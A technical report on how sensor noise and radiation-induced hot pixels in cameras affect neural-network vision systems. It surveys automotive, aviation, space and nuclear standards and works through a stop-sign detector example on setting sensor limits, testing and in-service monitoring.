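Vehicle rules mostly regulate what the whole car does. The US automatic emergency braking standard, whose deadline NHTSA has proposed to postpone by two years, includes tests with pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. A car that doesn't brake for a dummy in the dark because its camera is too noisy would fail, even without a rule about noise. But testing a new car doesn't show how its camera will perform after ten years of radiation damage.

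UN Regulation No. 157, which applies only to automated lane keeping systems, addresses sensor degradation more directly. It requires the manufacturer to provide evidence that wear and ageing won't reduce the sensing system's performance below the required minimum during the vehicle's lifetime. That minimum is a detection range, so the manufacturer still has to work out how many hot pixels the system can tolerate. The regulation doesn't cover ordinary emergency braking.

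Regulators' investigations have so far concerned visibility more than sensors. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving system after four crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA named sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions. These are similar to the conditions in the BSI example and affect light before it reaches the sensor. As with the IIHS tests, poor performance in such conditions doesn't show whether sensor noise contributed.

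Two of the standards are under revision. ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, less than two years after its publication. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a third edition of ISO 26262 in 2027. UL expected the new edition to align with ISO/PAS 8800 and add guidance on training data, and named predictive maintenance among the subjects the standard needs to cover.

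The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. Its scope still excludes nominal performance, so, at least in this part, noise from a working sensor remains under ISO 21448. The scope also exempts systems already in production or under development when the new edition is published. If another part of the revision adds requirements for ageing sensors, they won't apply to cameras already on the road unless the manufacturer modifies those cameras.

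## What aviation, space and nuclear standards require

Cameras in aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear robots receive much more radiation than cameras in cars, and all three sectors have long had rules on radiation damage to electronics. Each sector also has newer guidance on machine learning, usually written by a different committee. A damaged sensor that misleads a neural network concerns both the radiation and the machine learning committees.

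The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the US standards body RTCA charge for their standards, so the findings on IEC 62396 and DO-254 are based on those standards' titles, general design and use by regulators. The findings on the draft standard ARP6983 / ED-324 are based on slides about its seventh draft, and those on the European space sector's machine-learning handbook are based on its list of figures. The findings on guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, are based on the parts about safety assessment, data and verification. The findings on the space radiation standards and the nuclear rules are based on the documents' general approach.

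### Aircraft electronics and radiation

Aviation law requires a manufacturer to show that failures with worse effects are less likely, rather than setting a limit on camera noise. For a large aeroplane, a failure that could cause a crash with many deaths must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

IEC 62396 helps engineers include radiation in that calculation. They multiply the number of particles by a component's cross-section, which is the area that a particle would have to hit to cause an upset. The standard's nominal figure for 40,000 feet at 45 degrees latitude is 6,000 neutrons above 10 MeV per square centimetre per hour. Suppose a camera's image processor has a million bits of unprotected memory, each with a cross-section of 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres. The upset rate is:

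6,000 × 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

At one upset every 17,000 flight hours, a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about 18 upsets a year. An upset in a stored pixel value spoils one frame, but one in the gain setting could make every frame too bright until the camera restarts.

This method suits events that engineers can count and then clear. The title of the standard's main part refers to single-event effects, but hot pixels come from displacement damage, which persists and accumulates. A manufacturer could calculate every upset rate correctly without ever estimating how many hot pixels the camera will have after 15 years, even though the same neutrons cause both problems.

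DO-254, which EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-80, addresses design mistakes in electronic hardware, such as a logic error in an image-processing chip. The required effort depends on the design assurance level, which runs from A, for hardware whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for hardware whose failure has no effect on safety. DO-254 is guidance that regulators accept as one way to comply with the law, and most manufacturers follow it. It offers little help with hot pixels, because even a perfectly designed sensor develops them.

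### EASA's guidance on machine learning

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and deals with sensor noise more directly than the road-vehicle standards do.

EASA lists sensor noise as a source of "aleatory" uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and can't be removed by adding more training data. It asks applicants to reduce this uncertainty as far as practical, assess its effect on the whole system, and allow for it in any calculation of failure probability. It also asks them to test whether the finished network's output remains stable when its input fluctuates, for example because of "noise on sensors". These tests should cover all the conditions in which the network is meant to work, including extreme ones, but EASA lets the applicant decide how much noise to test.

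Hot pixels fit better into EASA's other category, "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Training images from new cameras don't show the defects found in old ones, and adding realistic defects to the training data would help. Under EASA's approach, whether this happens depends on how the applicant defines the operational design domain, the set of conditions the network has to handle. If that definition includes weather and daylight but not the sensor's age, the later checks on data and testing won't cover age either.

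EASA also asks applicants to test every pair of parameters in that domain. Ten parameters with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but 27 well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels. If sensor temperature and scene brightness were both parameters, the tests would include a hot camera in the dark. Testers could miss that case with the grids that Shahbeigi and colleagues proposed for cars. Pairwise tests might still omit a hot camera in the dark with many defects, because that case combines three parameters.

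Three other parts of EASA's guidance are relevant to the sensor:

- EASA warns that using one camera to collect training data and another in service can bias the data. The BSI stop-sign example accepted such a difference after a general comparison of the cameras.
- Applicants should test the network in its subsystem, with representative connections to the sensors that feed it. The guidance on this test doesn't specify whether the sensors should be new or old.
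- Applicants should record data in service to detect trends that reduce the safety margin, with target values, thresholds and evaluation periods set in advance. For aircraft, EASA suggests using the existing process for compulsory maintenance checks, which could include a check for hot pixels.

EASA also advises applicants who duplicate a function to check that the two copies don't make the same errors at the same time. Two cameras pass this check for hot pixels, which occur in different places on each sensor. If each camera misses an object in 2% of frames because of its own defects, both miss it in only 0.04%. But the second camera adds little when both miss the object because the scene is too dark.

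Issue 02 is guidance, but EASA can make parts of it binding for a particular aircraft through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that existing rules don't cover. EASA bases these conditions on the concept paper's objectives, as engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace explain in a comparison of European and US practice (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). The UK Civil Aviation Authority's special condition, *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, also refers to EASA's earlier guidance.

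EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, but general rules will not be in place soon. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual parts of aviation. EASA describes the first proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and its summary doesn't mention sensors. EASA (2026) has also consulted on Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, including operations in which no person is present.

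The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees case by case on the evidence required for certification. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's approval of a method for certifying a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. That network doesn't use a camera, so the case sets no precedent for image noise.

### The draft industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, are jointly developing a machine learning standard, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September 2025. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of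 31 December 2026. The supporting information and example applications are due in mid-2027.

As SAE International and EUROCAE describe the seventh draft, developers treat the hardware that supports a network, including sensors, as "random hardware". This works for a camera that suddenly stops or loses a row of pixels, because engineers can assign such failures an hourly rate. It works less well for hot pixels, for the same reason as under ISO 26262, and the problem is worse in the air. By the earlier estimate, an 8.3-megapixel camera on a long-haul aircraft gains a hot pixel about every 5 flying hours at ISO 3200.

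The same presentation describes a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. If the camera deteriorates, the certified software is unchanged and still correct in that sense, but its output may be worse than the test results showed. The presentation also calls for system-level requirements on performance and data quality, and a manufacturer could include a limit on sensor damage in these requirements.

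EASA won't initially accept networks in items at assurance levels A or B, the most critical, and the draft standard goes no higher than level C. This reduces the immediate risk from noisy cameras, because a network can't yet be an essential part of a landing in which a wrong output could cause a crash. However, a level C system may still not tolerate an old sensor.

### A camera that guides a landing

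Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed a system that finds a runway with a forward-looking camera and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. EASA and Daedalean studied the system in a joint 2020 project, which examined problems such as how to guarantee a neural network's performance. They followed this with a second project, and the FAA published its own study in 2022.

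The landing guidance system described in EASA's concept paper is for small private aircraft landing on hard runways in clear daylight, when shot noise and hot pixels matter least. The camera is its only external sensor, but the network just advises the pilot, who can also see the runway. In EASA's breakdown of functions, the camera monitors itself, while the main processor monitors the characteristics of the image, determines whether to switch off the guidance, and can signal the pilot to abandon the landing. The breakdown doesn't give a noise level or number of defective pixels that would trigger these actions.

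To a camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view, a runway 30 metres wide and 3 kilometres away appears about 37 pixels wide. If the network places the runway's edges one pixel too far apart, the aircraft's distance from the runway, calculated from the runway's known width, will be about 80 metres too short.

The aircraft's estimated height is less sensitive to pixel errors. From the usual 3-degree approach path, a runway 1,000 metres long is about 48 pixels high in the image. If the distance is correct, a one-pixel error in the runway's image height changes the calculated approach angle by about 0.06 degrees. On a conventional radio landing system, the pilot's needle reaches the end of its scale at a deviation of about 0.7 degrees. An isolated hot pixel that moves one edge of the runway by a pixel would therefore do little harm.

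A lasting error is more of a concern than a random one. On a steady approach, the point the aircraft is flying towards stays in the same place in the image while the rest of the runway spreads out around it, so a defect near that point can affect many successive frames. Suppose random noise moves an edge by 1 pixel per frame and a defect moves it by a constant 0.5 pixels. Averaging 25 frames reduces the random error to 0.2 pixels but leaves the defect's error unchanged. Software that treats all errors as random would report an uncertainty of 0.2 pixels, less than half the actual error.

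Cameras on small aircraft would develop few hot pixels. If an aircraft flies 200 hours a year at about 3 kilometres, Theuwissen's mountain results suggest that each year's flying does as much damage as 83 days at sea level. An 8.3-megapixel sensor would then gain about 105 hot pixels in 15 years at ISO 400, compared with 87 in a car. The same system on an airliner would have about 3,000, so approval for a small aircraft would be weak evidence that the system is suitable for an airliner.

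### How a space mission sets a defect budget

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes standards for European space projects. Its standards become binding when a customer includes them in a contract, while its handbooks are advisory. The ECSS radiation standards cover total ionizing dose, single-event effects and displacement damage, which is the main cause of hot pixels.

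Engineers calculate how many protons and electrons the spacecraft will encounter in its orbit, including those from solar storms. They then work out how many will reach the camera through the spacecraft's walls and convert the result into an ionizing dose and a displacement dose. They multiply both doses by a safety margin, often 2, and irradiate sample sensors to at least those levels. The test results show whether the sensor will still meet its specification at the end of the mission.

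The formula from Antonsanti and colleagues' proton tests shows how to turn such a dose into a number of defects. If a mission expects a displacement dose of 100 TeV per gram, a margin of 2 gives 200. For a one-megapixel sensor with the same small pixels, μ is:

2.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 1.28 × 200 = 0.0061

About 6,100 pixels would therefore be damaged. With a 0.1-second exposure and a tolerance of 100 extra electrons, a pixel counts as defective if it leaks more than 1,000 electrons per second. At 22 °C, the average damaged pixel leaks 4,000 electrons per second, so the share of damaged pixels above the limit is exp(−1,000/4,000), or 78%. The budget would have to allow about 4,800 hot pixels.

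Cooling the sensor to −20 °C would reduce the leakage by a factor of 40 to 60, and the same formula then predicts less than one hot pixel. This estimate is too low, because some defects leak far more than the exponential distribution predicts, but the large reduction in leakage explains why space cameras often have coolers. The budget depends as much on the sensor's temperature and the electron tolerance as on the radiation.

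### Does the budget reach the algorithm?

ECSS has a standard for specifying the performance of star sensors, which are cameras that work out a spacecraft's orientation by measuring the positions of stars. The standard divides the error in the measured orientation into several parts, one of which comes from differences between pixels, including unusually high dark current in individual "hot" pixels. The customer can therefore limit the effect of hot pixels on the measured orientation, instead of only limiting their number.

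This is possible because the algorithm is simple. The software finds the centre of a star by averaging the positions of the surrounding pixels, with more weight on the brighter ones. If the star supplies S electrons and a hot pixel r pixels from its centre adds q more, the calculated centre moves by:

qr / (S + q)

If a star contributes 10,000 electrons and a hot pixel 2 pixels away contributes 200, the star's measured position shifts by 0.04 pixels. In a camera with 1,024 pixels across 20 degrees, that is about 2.8 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If the sensor averages ten stars and the defect affects only one, the pointing error falls to about 0.3 arcseconds. An engineer can work backwards from the required accuracy to the tolerable leakage.

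There is no such formula for a neural network that finds craters or a landing site, so its developers have to measure the effect by testing the network on images with realistic damage. The ECSS (2024) machine-learning handbook might encourage such tests, because its list of figures includes robustness to input variation, a classification of machine-learning failures and an example table for failure mode and effects analysis. Two other figures come from an EASA paper, so the handbook draws on aviation's work. The list doesn't show whether the handbook connects input variation to a radiation dose, and even if it does, a handbook wouldn't make that connection compulsory.

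Gallon and colleagues' comet images could be a starting point. Their defect counts don't come from a dose calculation, but once a mission has set its radiation budget, its engineers could replace those counts with the number of defects expected under that budget.

### Cameras in nuclear plants

Nuclear rules are strict about ageing, but mostly for equipment that a plant installs permanently. In the US, 10 CFR 50.49 covers electrical equipment that is important to safety in power reactors and has to work in harsh conditions. Operators must account for the radiation dose over the equipment's installed life and during the worst accident the plant is designed to withstand. If they qualify the equipment by testing, they must first age it to its end-of-life condition.

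If a plant made an AI camera part of that equipment, the rule would come close to requiring the plant to test an old sensor together with its neural network. The rule usually doesn't cover an inspection robot that staff bring in for one job. The UK instead requires the plant's operator to justify safety in a safety case, and sets no general dose limit for cameras.

Robot designers usually choose a camera by the total radiation dose it can survive. They divide that dose by the expected dose rate and a safety margin to get the camera's allowed working time. With a margin of 2, a camera that can survive 1,000 gray can work for about 17 hours at 30 gray per hour.

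This calculation predicts when the camera will fail, but not when its images will become unsuitable for the vision algorithm. At 3 gray per minute, the highest rate in the robot test described earlier, the same camera would survive for more than 5 hours, but visual odometry could fail in the first minute. A robot that relies on visual odometry needs a limit on dose rate as well as total dose.

In February 2017, TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, withdrew a robot from the Unit 2 reactor's containment vessel after about two hours because radiation had darkened its camera image. TEPCO also used noise in the images to estimate the dose rate. The people controlling the robot could see the picture getting worse, but an autonomous robot would have to recognise the problem itself.

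Regulators are more cautious about AI than about cameras. In September 2024, the US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a joint paper that offers principles rather than requirements. They advise developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and to use existing safety engineering where it applies, such as conventional protection that doesn't depend on the AI. If conventional equipment can stop a robot before it does harm, an error caused by a damaged sensor matters less, even if no one has measured the damage.

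### Comparing the three sectors

In the table, "not found" means that the material described in this section contains no such link, although a full text may.

| | Aviation | Space | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Law: severe failures must be rare | ECSS radiation standards, when a contract includes them | US: age and qualify installed safety equipment; UK: a safety case |
| Guidance | IEC 62396, DO-254 and EASA's concept paper; ED-324 is still a draft | ECSS machine-learning handbook | Joint paper by three regulators |
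| Common practice | Follow DO-254 for hardware | Add a dose margin and cool the sensor | Choose a camera by total dose |
| Link from noise to the network's accuracy | Guidance: EASA's stability tests | Not found for neural networks | Not found |
| Link from permanent damage to the network's accuracy | Only through general clauses | Not found for neural networks, but exists for star sensors | Not found for robots |

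Aviation has the most specific guidance on noise, because EASA asks applicants to test a neural network on noisy inputs. We found no requirement or guidance to run the same test with the hot pixels of an old camera.

Space missions have the best basis for such a test, because a contract can already require an estimate of displacement damage. A customer can also specify the damage's effect on the final measurement, as with star sensors, but each mission decides whether to do the same for a neural network.

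US nuclear plants must age certain equipment before testing it, a requirement more demanding than those for aviation or space. It doesn't normally apply to the mobile robots most likely to use AI vision, whose makers generally rely on a total-dose rating.

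## Setting sensor limits, testing them and monitoring the camera

None of the standards described so far gives a manufacturer a figure for how much noise and damage its vision system can tolerate. The manufacturer can set its own limits in six steps:

1. Define the worst light, temperature and sensor age in which the system has to work.
2. Calculate the sensor's noise and number of defective pixels in those conditions.
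3. Increase the noise and defects in test images until the detector fails its requirement.
4. Set limits below that level, with a margin for uncertainty.
5. Test the detector with the sensor at its limits.
6. Monitor each camera in service to check that it stays within them.

This worked example uses the stop-sign detector from the BSI document, which has to find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. It also uses the sensor from the pedestrian example. The detector's results are invented to illustrate the method.

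### How a detector can meet the 95% and still miss signs

At 13.4 metres per second (30 mph) and 30 frames per second, the car covers the 80 metres in 6 seconds and records about 179 frames. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 30 metres, so only the first 50 metres, or about 112 frames, help the car stop comfortably.

If misses are independent, the chance of missing ten particular frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. A run of ten could start at many points in the approach, but the chance of at least one such run is still only about 10⁻¹¹. However, the 95% requirement also allows the case noted earlier, in which the detector detects 19 signs in every frame and misses the twentieth entirely. The table shows cases in between, and in every row the detector succeeds in 95% of frames.

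| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Chance of missing ten given frames |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 frame | 10⁻¹³ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.01% |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1.9% |
| 100% | Whole encounter | 5% |

The harm that a run does depends on the tracker. *The missing link* (2021) works through a safety case for a car whose tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses at 10 frames per second. At the car's top speed of 40 km/h, it travels 10 metres in that time. (The detector in that case uses lidar, but the arithmetic is the same for a camera.)

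It is safer to start with a requirement for the whole encounter and derive the per-frame requirement from it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a network that recognises a sign while an aircraft taxis. The system is required to fail to confirm the sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. It confirms a sign only after detecting it in a minimum number of frames.

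Suppose a detector must succeed in at least four of seven frames. If it succeeds in 95% of frames and its misses are independent, it would fail in 1.9 of every 10,000 operations, which just meets the target. If the misses always coincided, it would fail in 500 of every 10,000.

ISO/PAS 8800 is little help with this derivation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says the standard assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

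### Which errors persist during an approach

Shot noise is independent from frame to frame, so averaging over frames reduces it. In the earlier example, a detection margin of 2 and random score changes with a standard deviation of 1 gave a 2.3% chance of a miss. Averaging the scores of ten frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.32 and the chance of a miss to less than one in a billion.

If poor light lowers the sign's average score by 3, to 1 below the threshold, the detector misses the sign in 84% of single frames. Averaging ten frames raises the miss rate to 99.9%, because it also evens out the noise that sometimes pushes the score over the threshold. A tracker that accepts a sign after three detections in a row would do better, but would still find this sign in only about 31% of encounters.

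Low light can last for the whole approach, although the headlamps light the sign more strongly as the car gets closer. Stop signs are retroreflective, so the difficult case is a worn or dirty sign.

A hot pixel stays in one place in the image while a sign moves across it. For example, a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view might see a sign 75 cm wide and 3 metres to the side of the car's path. At 80 metres, the sign is about 10 pixels wide and moves outwards by 0.2 pixels per frame, so a hot pixel at its outer edge can remain on it for about 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds.

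The same defect can also affect one encounter after another. Between 80 and 30 metres, the sign passes over roughly 2,000 of the sensor's 1.3 million pixels. If the sensor has 27 hot pixels, the estimate for 15 years on the road at ISO 3200, there is about a 4% chance that at least one is on that path. About 4% of cars would then have a hot pixel on the sign at almost every similar junction, while the rest would have none there. The image signal processor (ISP) should correct most such defects, but those it misses won't be spread evenly across the fleet.

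### From the worst night to a limit

Suppose the maker sets the sensor's limits for a worn sign on an unlit road that gives each pixel 20 electrons in a 17-millisecond exposure, with the sensor at 85 °C and 15 years old. These worst-case values may never occur together, since few sensors will be that hot after dark. A maker that excludes the combination should have evidence, such as temperature records from its own cars.

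At 85 °C, this sensor collects about 17 electrons of dark charge and has a read noise of 2 electrons. Its dark noise, the random error of a pixel that receives no light, is √(17 + 2²), or 4.6 electrons. The growth law predicts 27 hot pixels, but its constants are uncertain, so there could be about 60.

To find the noise level at which the detector fails, the maker adds different levels of noise to raw recordings and runs the detector at each one. Suppose its success rate falls to 95% of frames when dark noise reaches 6.0 electrons. The maker also places hot pixels on the sign, since randomly placed ones would rarely fall there, and increases their number and brightness until the detector fails.

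A detector can perform better as image quality falls. Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles*, measured two detectors at six noise levels and seven levels of blur. In the sharpest images, average precision for pedestrians fell from 33.9% to 19.7% as noise rose from 1 to 25 grey levels. But at a noise of 5 grey levels, the detector used for cars scored 18.8% in the sharpest images and 24.7% in slightly blurred ones. A tester who tried only the extremes, or varied noise and blur separately, would have missed this improvement.

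**Margin.** Suppose the failing level of 6.0 electrons is uncertain by 0.4 electrons because the maker had few test images, and by 0.3 because the added noise isn't perfectly realistic. The combined uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 electrons. Subtracting twice that from the failing level gives a limit of 5.0 electrons, slightly above the 4.6 expected from the sensor.

At the limit, the variance is 45, of which 20 comes from the sign's own light. No limit on the sensor can reduce that part, so the requirement also has to specify a minimum amount of light. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose writing such conditions into the performance requirement. Their example requires a network to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away under a listed set of conditions. In the same form, the stop-sign detector would have to succeed in 95% of frames within 80 metres, provided that:

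- the sign's pixels average at least 20 electrons
- dark noise is at most 5 electrons
- the sensor has at most 60 hot pixels

The factory needs a stricter limit for new cameras, because they will deteriorate. *Automotive mass production of camera systems* (Braun, 2022) uses these end-of-line inspection limits as its main illustration of why image quality has to be linked to AI performance. The inspection also has to allow for temperature. At 25 °C, the example sensor would collect only about 0.35 electrons of dark charge in 17 milliseconds, far less than its read noise. A one-second exposure would collect about 20, making a bad sensor easier to identify.

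### How many encounters to test

If the detector misses no signs in n independent encounters, the tester can rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, this gives n of about 3/p. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of signs therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If it misses one, the tester needs about 4,700 encounters in total, and if it misses two, about 6,300. Ruling out the extreme case in which the detector misses 5% of signs entirely takes only 59 encounters without a miss.

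The tester has to count complete approaches to a sign, not frames. A set of 3,000 frames covers only 17 complete approaches, and 17 approaches without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 16%. Driving past the same sign many times doesn't help much, because its wear and position stay the same.

A detector has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. One with a rate of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time.

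These numbers apply to each noise condition that the maker claims. Testing new and old sensors, both cool and hot, on lit and unlit roads means eight conditions and 24,000 encounters. The maker could test only the worst condition, but it would first need evidence that the other seven are easier. The car detector's better score on blurred images is a reason not to assume that they are.

The number of cameras tested also matters because of hot pixels. If the maker tests one camera 3,000 times and that camera has no defect on the sign's path, the tests provide no evidence about the 4% of cameras that do. To show that fewer than 5% of cameras have a harmful defect, the maker needs to test 59 cameras and find no harmful defect in any of them, or run a simulation with many different defect maps.

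### What each kind of test can prove

| Test | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to simulated scenes or finished images | That a weakness exists, and how the tracker and brakes respond to it | The noise may not match the sensor, so miss rates may be wrong |
| Noise and defects added to raw recordings | The level at which the detector fails on real scenes | It relies on a prediction of how the sensor will age |
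| Artificially aged sensors | How real damage looks after the camera's own correction | Few samples, and the ageing method may cause the wrong damage |
| Road data | The miss rate in the conditions the cars encountered | Old sensors and extreme conditions are rare |

The main advantage of simulation is that testers can control the timing of errors. The software from Possenti and colleagues can add a fault to consecutive frames and label each affected frame, so a tester can check whether a tracker can still follow an object after a ten-frame gap.

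Other simulations examine how a missed object affects the car. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) reports 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic signals. In 9,661 of them, the researchers altered the information passing from the vision system to the driving software. Missed detections, delayed data and phantom objects each significantly raised the odds of a collision. The simulations deliberately left out sensor noise, so a maker would need to supply realistic sequences of missed detections from its own camera tests.

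Adding modelled noise and defects to raw recordings is the best way to find the level at which the vision system fails, because real scenes then pass through the camera's normal processing with the right amount of noise. The results depend on the accuracy of the noise and defect model, and a good match with a new camera doesn't show that the model predicts how an old one behaves.

A maker can check its predictions by ageing real sensors. *Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime* (2024), a master's thesis, describes repeated thermal shocks to an automotive sensor made by onsemi. The shocks affected performance too little for the author to predict the sensor's remaining life. This is weak evidence that such sensors age well, because rapid temperature changes mainly strain joints and materials and don't cause the displacement damage behind most hot pixels. A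 neutron beam would be a better test because it does cause that damage.

Only road data includes everything that happens on real roads, but it is slow to collect. At ten suitable signs per hour, 3,000 encounters would take 300 hours of night driving in cars with old sensors. Someone also has to identify the signs that the detector missed.

A reasonable plan would set the limit using raw recordings with added defects, use a few neutron-irradiated sensors to check that those defects are realistic, and use road data to confirm the results for new cameras.

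### Monitoring the camera in service

The limit in the example applies to dark noise, which many sensors can measure while the vehicle is driving. These sensors have dark reference pixels, which are rows of pixels under an opaque cover at the edge of the chip. Comparing 10,000 of these pixels across two successive frames can give the dark noise to within about 0.7%, easily accurate enough to distinguish 4.6 electrons from 5.0.

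Dark reference pixels can't measure how much light reaches the camera from the sign. They are also of little use for counting defects. In the example, they make up 0.8% of the sensor, so on average they would contain only 0.2 of the 27 hot pixels.

The camera can use the movement of the scene to count the other defects. In *Image Sensor Nonuniformity Correction by a Scene-Based Maximum Likelihood Approach*, Geese (2013) considers laboratory calibration unsatisfactory because the differences between pixels change with temperature and time, so his method estimates those differences from ordinary scenes.

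Suppose details in the scene typically make a pixel differ from its neighbours by 100 electrons in one frame. Averaging 10,000 unrelated frames shrinks that difference to about 1 electron, so a defect that adds 20 electrons stands out. At one frame per second, collecting these frames takes less than three hours of driving. Blinking pixels are harder to find, as with the methods described earlier.

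**Estimating noise from the image.** Wischow, Irmisch and colleagues (2024) developed a neural network that takes patches of 128 by 128 pixels from an unprocessed image, along with metadata such as the camera's gain, exposure time and temperature. It estimates shot noise, dark-current noise and read noise separately. A fourth output measures any mismatch between the image and the metadata, which may be a sign of damage, as mentioned earlier.

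The network needed the metadata to estimate noise accurately. On simulated noise, its typical error for dark-current noise was about 0.3 grey levels when it received eleven camera parameters, 2 to 3 with only gain, exposure time and temperature, and 3 to 4 without metadata. Some manufacturers would share the parameters only under a confidentiality agreement, so the researchers had to leave those manufacturers' cameras out of the paper.

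The estimator's error with full metadata was about 1.2 to 1.3 grey levels on read noise recorded from a scientific-grade camera. This error equals about 0.5 electrons if the stop-sign camera's gain makes 100 electrons count as white, which is more than the gap between the expected dark noise and the limit. The estimator is therefore less suitable than dark reference pixels for enforcing this limit.

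It is better suited to detecting larger, unexpected changes. The mismatch output registered noise of 5 grey levels that the researchers added to images from a dark cellar. But it also indicated a mismatch for about 25 seconds of a 100-second recording in a car park, where the camera was working normally but large parts of the image were underexposed. A night-driving system would often encounter such images.

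Wischow's (2024) dissertation, *Camera Self-Health-Maintenance by means of Sensor Artificial Intelligence*, places the estimator in a larger system that also adjusts the camera. He names high-dynamic-range scenes as a remaining limitation, which is serious for night driving.

**Comparing sensors.** The car can also check its camera against radar, which darkness hardly affects. Possenti and colleagues cite a study that used radar as a fault-free reference to diagnose camera and lidar faults. They also warn that combining sensors can hide a fault without identifying which sensor has it. A car whose radar compensates for a failing camera may appear to work normally until it needs the camera for a task radar can't do, such as reading a stop sign.

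For signs, a map is a better reference. The car can record how many mapped stop signs its camera misses and raise an alarm after two misses in 100 signs. A camera with a true miss rate of 0.1% would trigger this alarm in about 0.5% of sets of 100 signs, and one with a rate of 5% would trigger it in 96%. But the faulty camera would pass 40 signs on average before its second miss, so the car would have to use the map to stop at the signs the camera missed. Removed or hidden signs would also count as misses unless someone updated the map.

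### False alarms

A monitor that checks 30 frames per second checks 108,000 frames an hour. If one frame in a million causes a false alarm, there will be one about every nine hours, or 54 a year in a car driven 500 hours a year.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps only if false alarms in different frames are independent. If they are, and one frame in 1,000 causes a false alarm, three given frames will all do so one time in a billion, or about once every 9,000 hours. But false alarms can cluster in the dark, as missed signs can. The estimator's mismatches in the car park lasted for many seconds, so requiring three in a row would not have prevented an alarm.

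A longer wait also delays genuine alarms. The delay is acceptable for hot pixels, which accumulate over years, because the car can update its defect map or request a service appointment. But a failed row or a sudden rise in noise needs a response within seconds.

### What the car can do about a degraded camera

The mildest response is to change the camera's settings. Wischow, Gallego and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot in a dimly lit car park. The camera's built-in control kept lengthening the exposure, which blurred the image. With those settings, the detector reached an average precision of 26% for cars. Their system estimated the blur and noise, then shortened the exposure and raised the gain, and average precision reached 61%. This was a single demonstration with about 200 cars per configuration.

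Their system took about 3 seconds to respond on the robot's modest computer. In that time, the car in the stop-sign example would travel 40 metres, half the distance in which it has to find the sign. Changing the settings also fails when the light is too dim for an exposure short enough to avoid blur.

**Driving more slowly** lets the car get closer to a sign before it has to react. With a one-second delay before braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 43 metres to stop from 13.4 metres per second but only 22 metres from 9 metres per second. At about half the distance, the sign covers about four times as many pixels and receives about four times as much light from the headlamps. Slowing down won't help if the camera has stopped sending new images. The car also has to slow down before it knows that there is a sign, so it may need to drive slowly for the whole journey, which can be dangerous on a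 fast road.

As on an aircraft, switching to a second camera helps when the first has a defect of its own, but it helps much less in the dark. Suppose each camera misses 5% of signs, 4 percentage points because of darkness that affects both and 1 point because of its own defects. Using both cameras reduces the miss rate only to about 4%, not the 0.25% a maker would calculate by treating the cameras as independent.

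Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so darkness doesn't affect them the way it affects a camera. But radar can't read the sign, and lidar could help only if the maker had trained its software to recognise a sign from its shape and reflective surface.

If the car hands over to a driver who needs 10 seconds to take control, it travels 134 metres in that time. Even if it requested the handover as soon as the sign came within 80 metres, it would pass the sign before the driver was ready. The monitor therefore has to request the handover because the camera has degraded, before any sign is in view. Nascimento and colleagues note that human drivers often respond late to handovers and become less vigilant over time. Frequent false alarms could make that worse. Driverless cars cannot use this method because they have nobody to take over.

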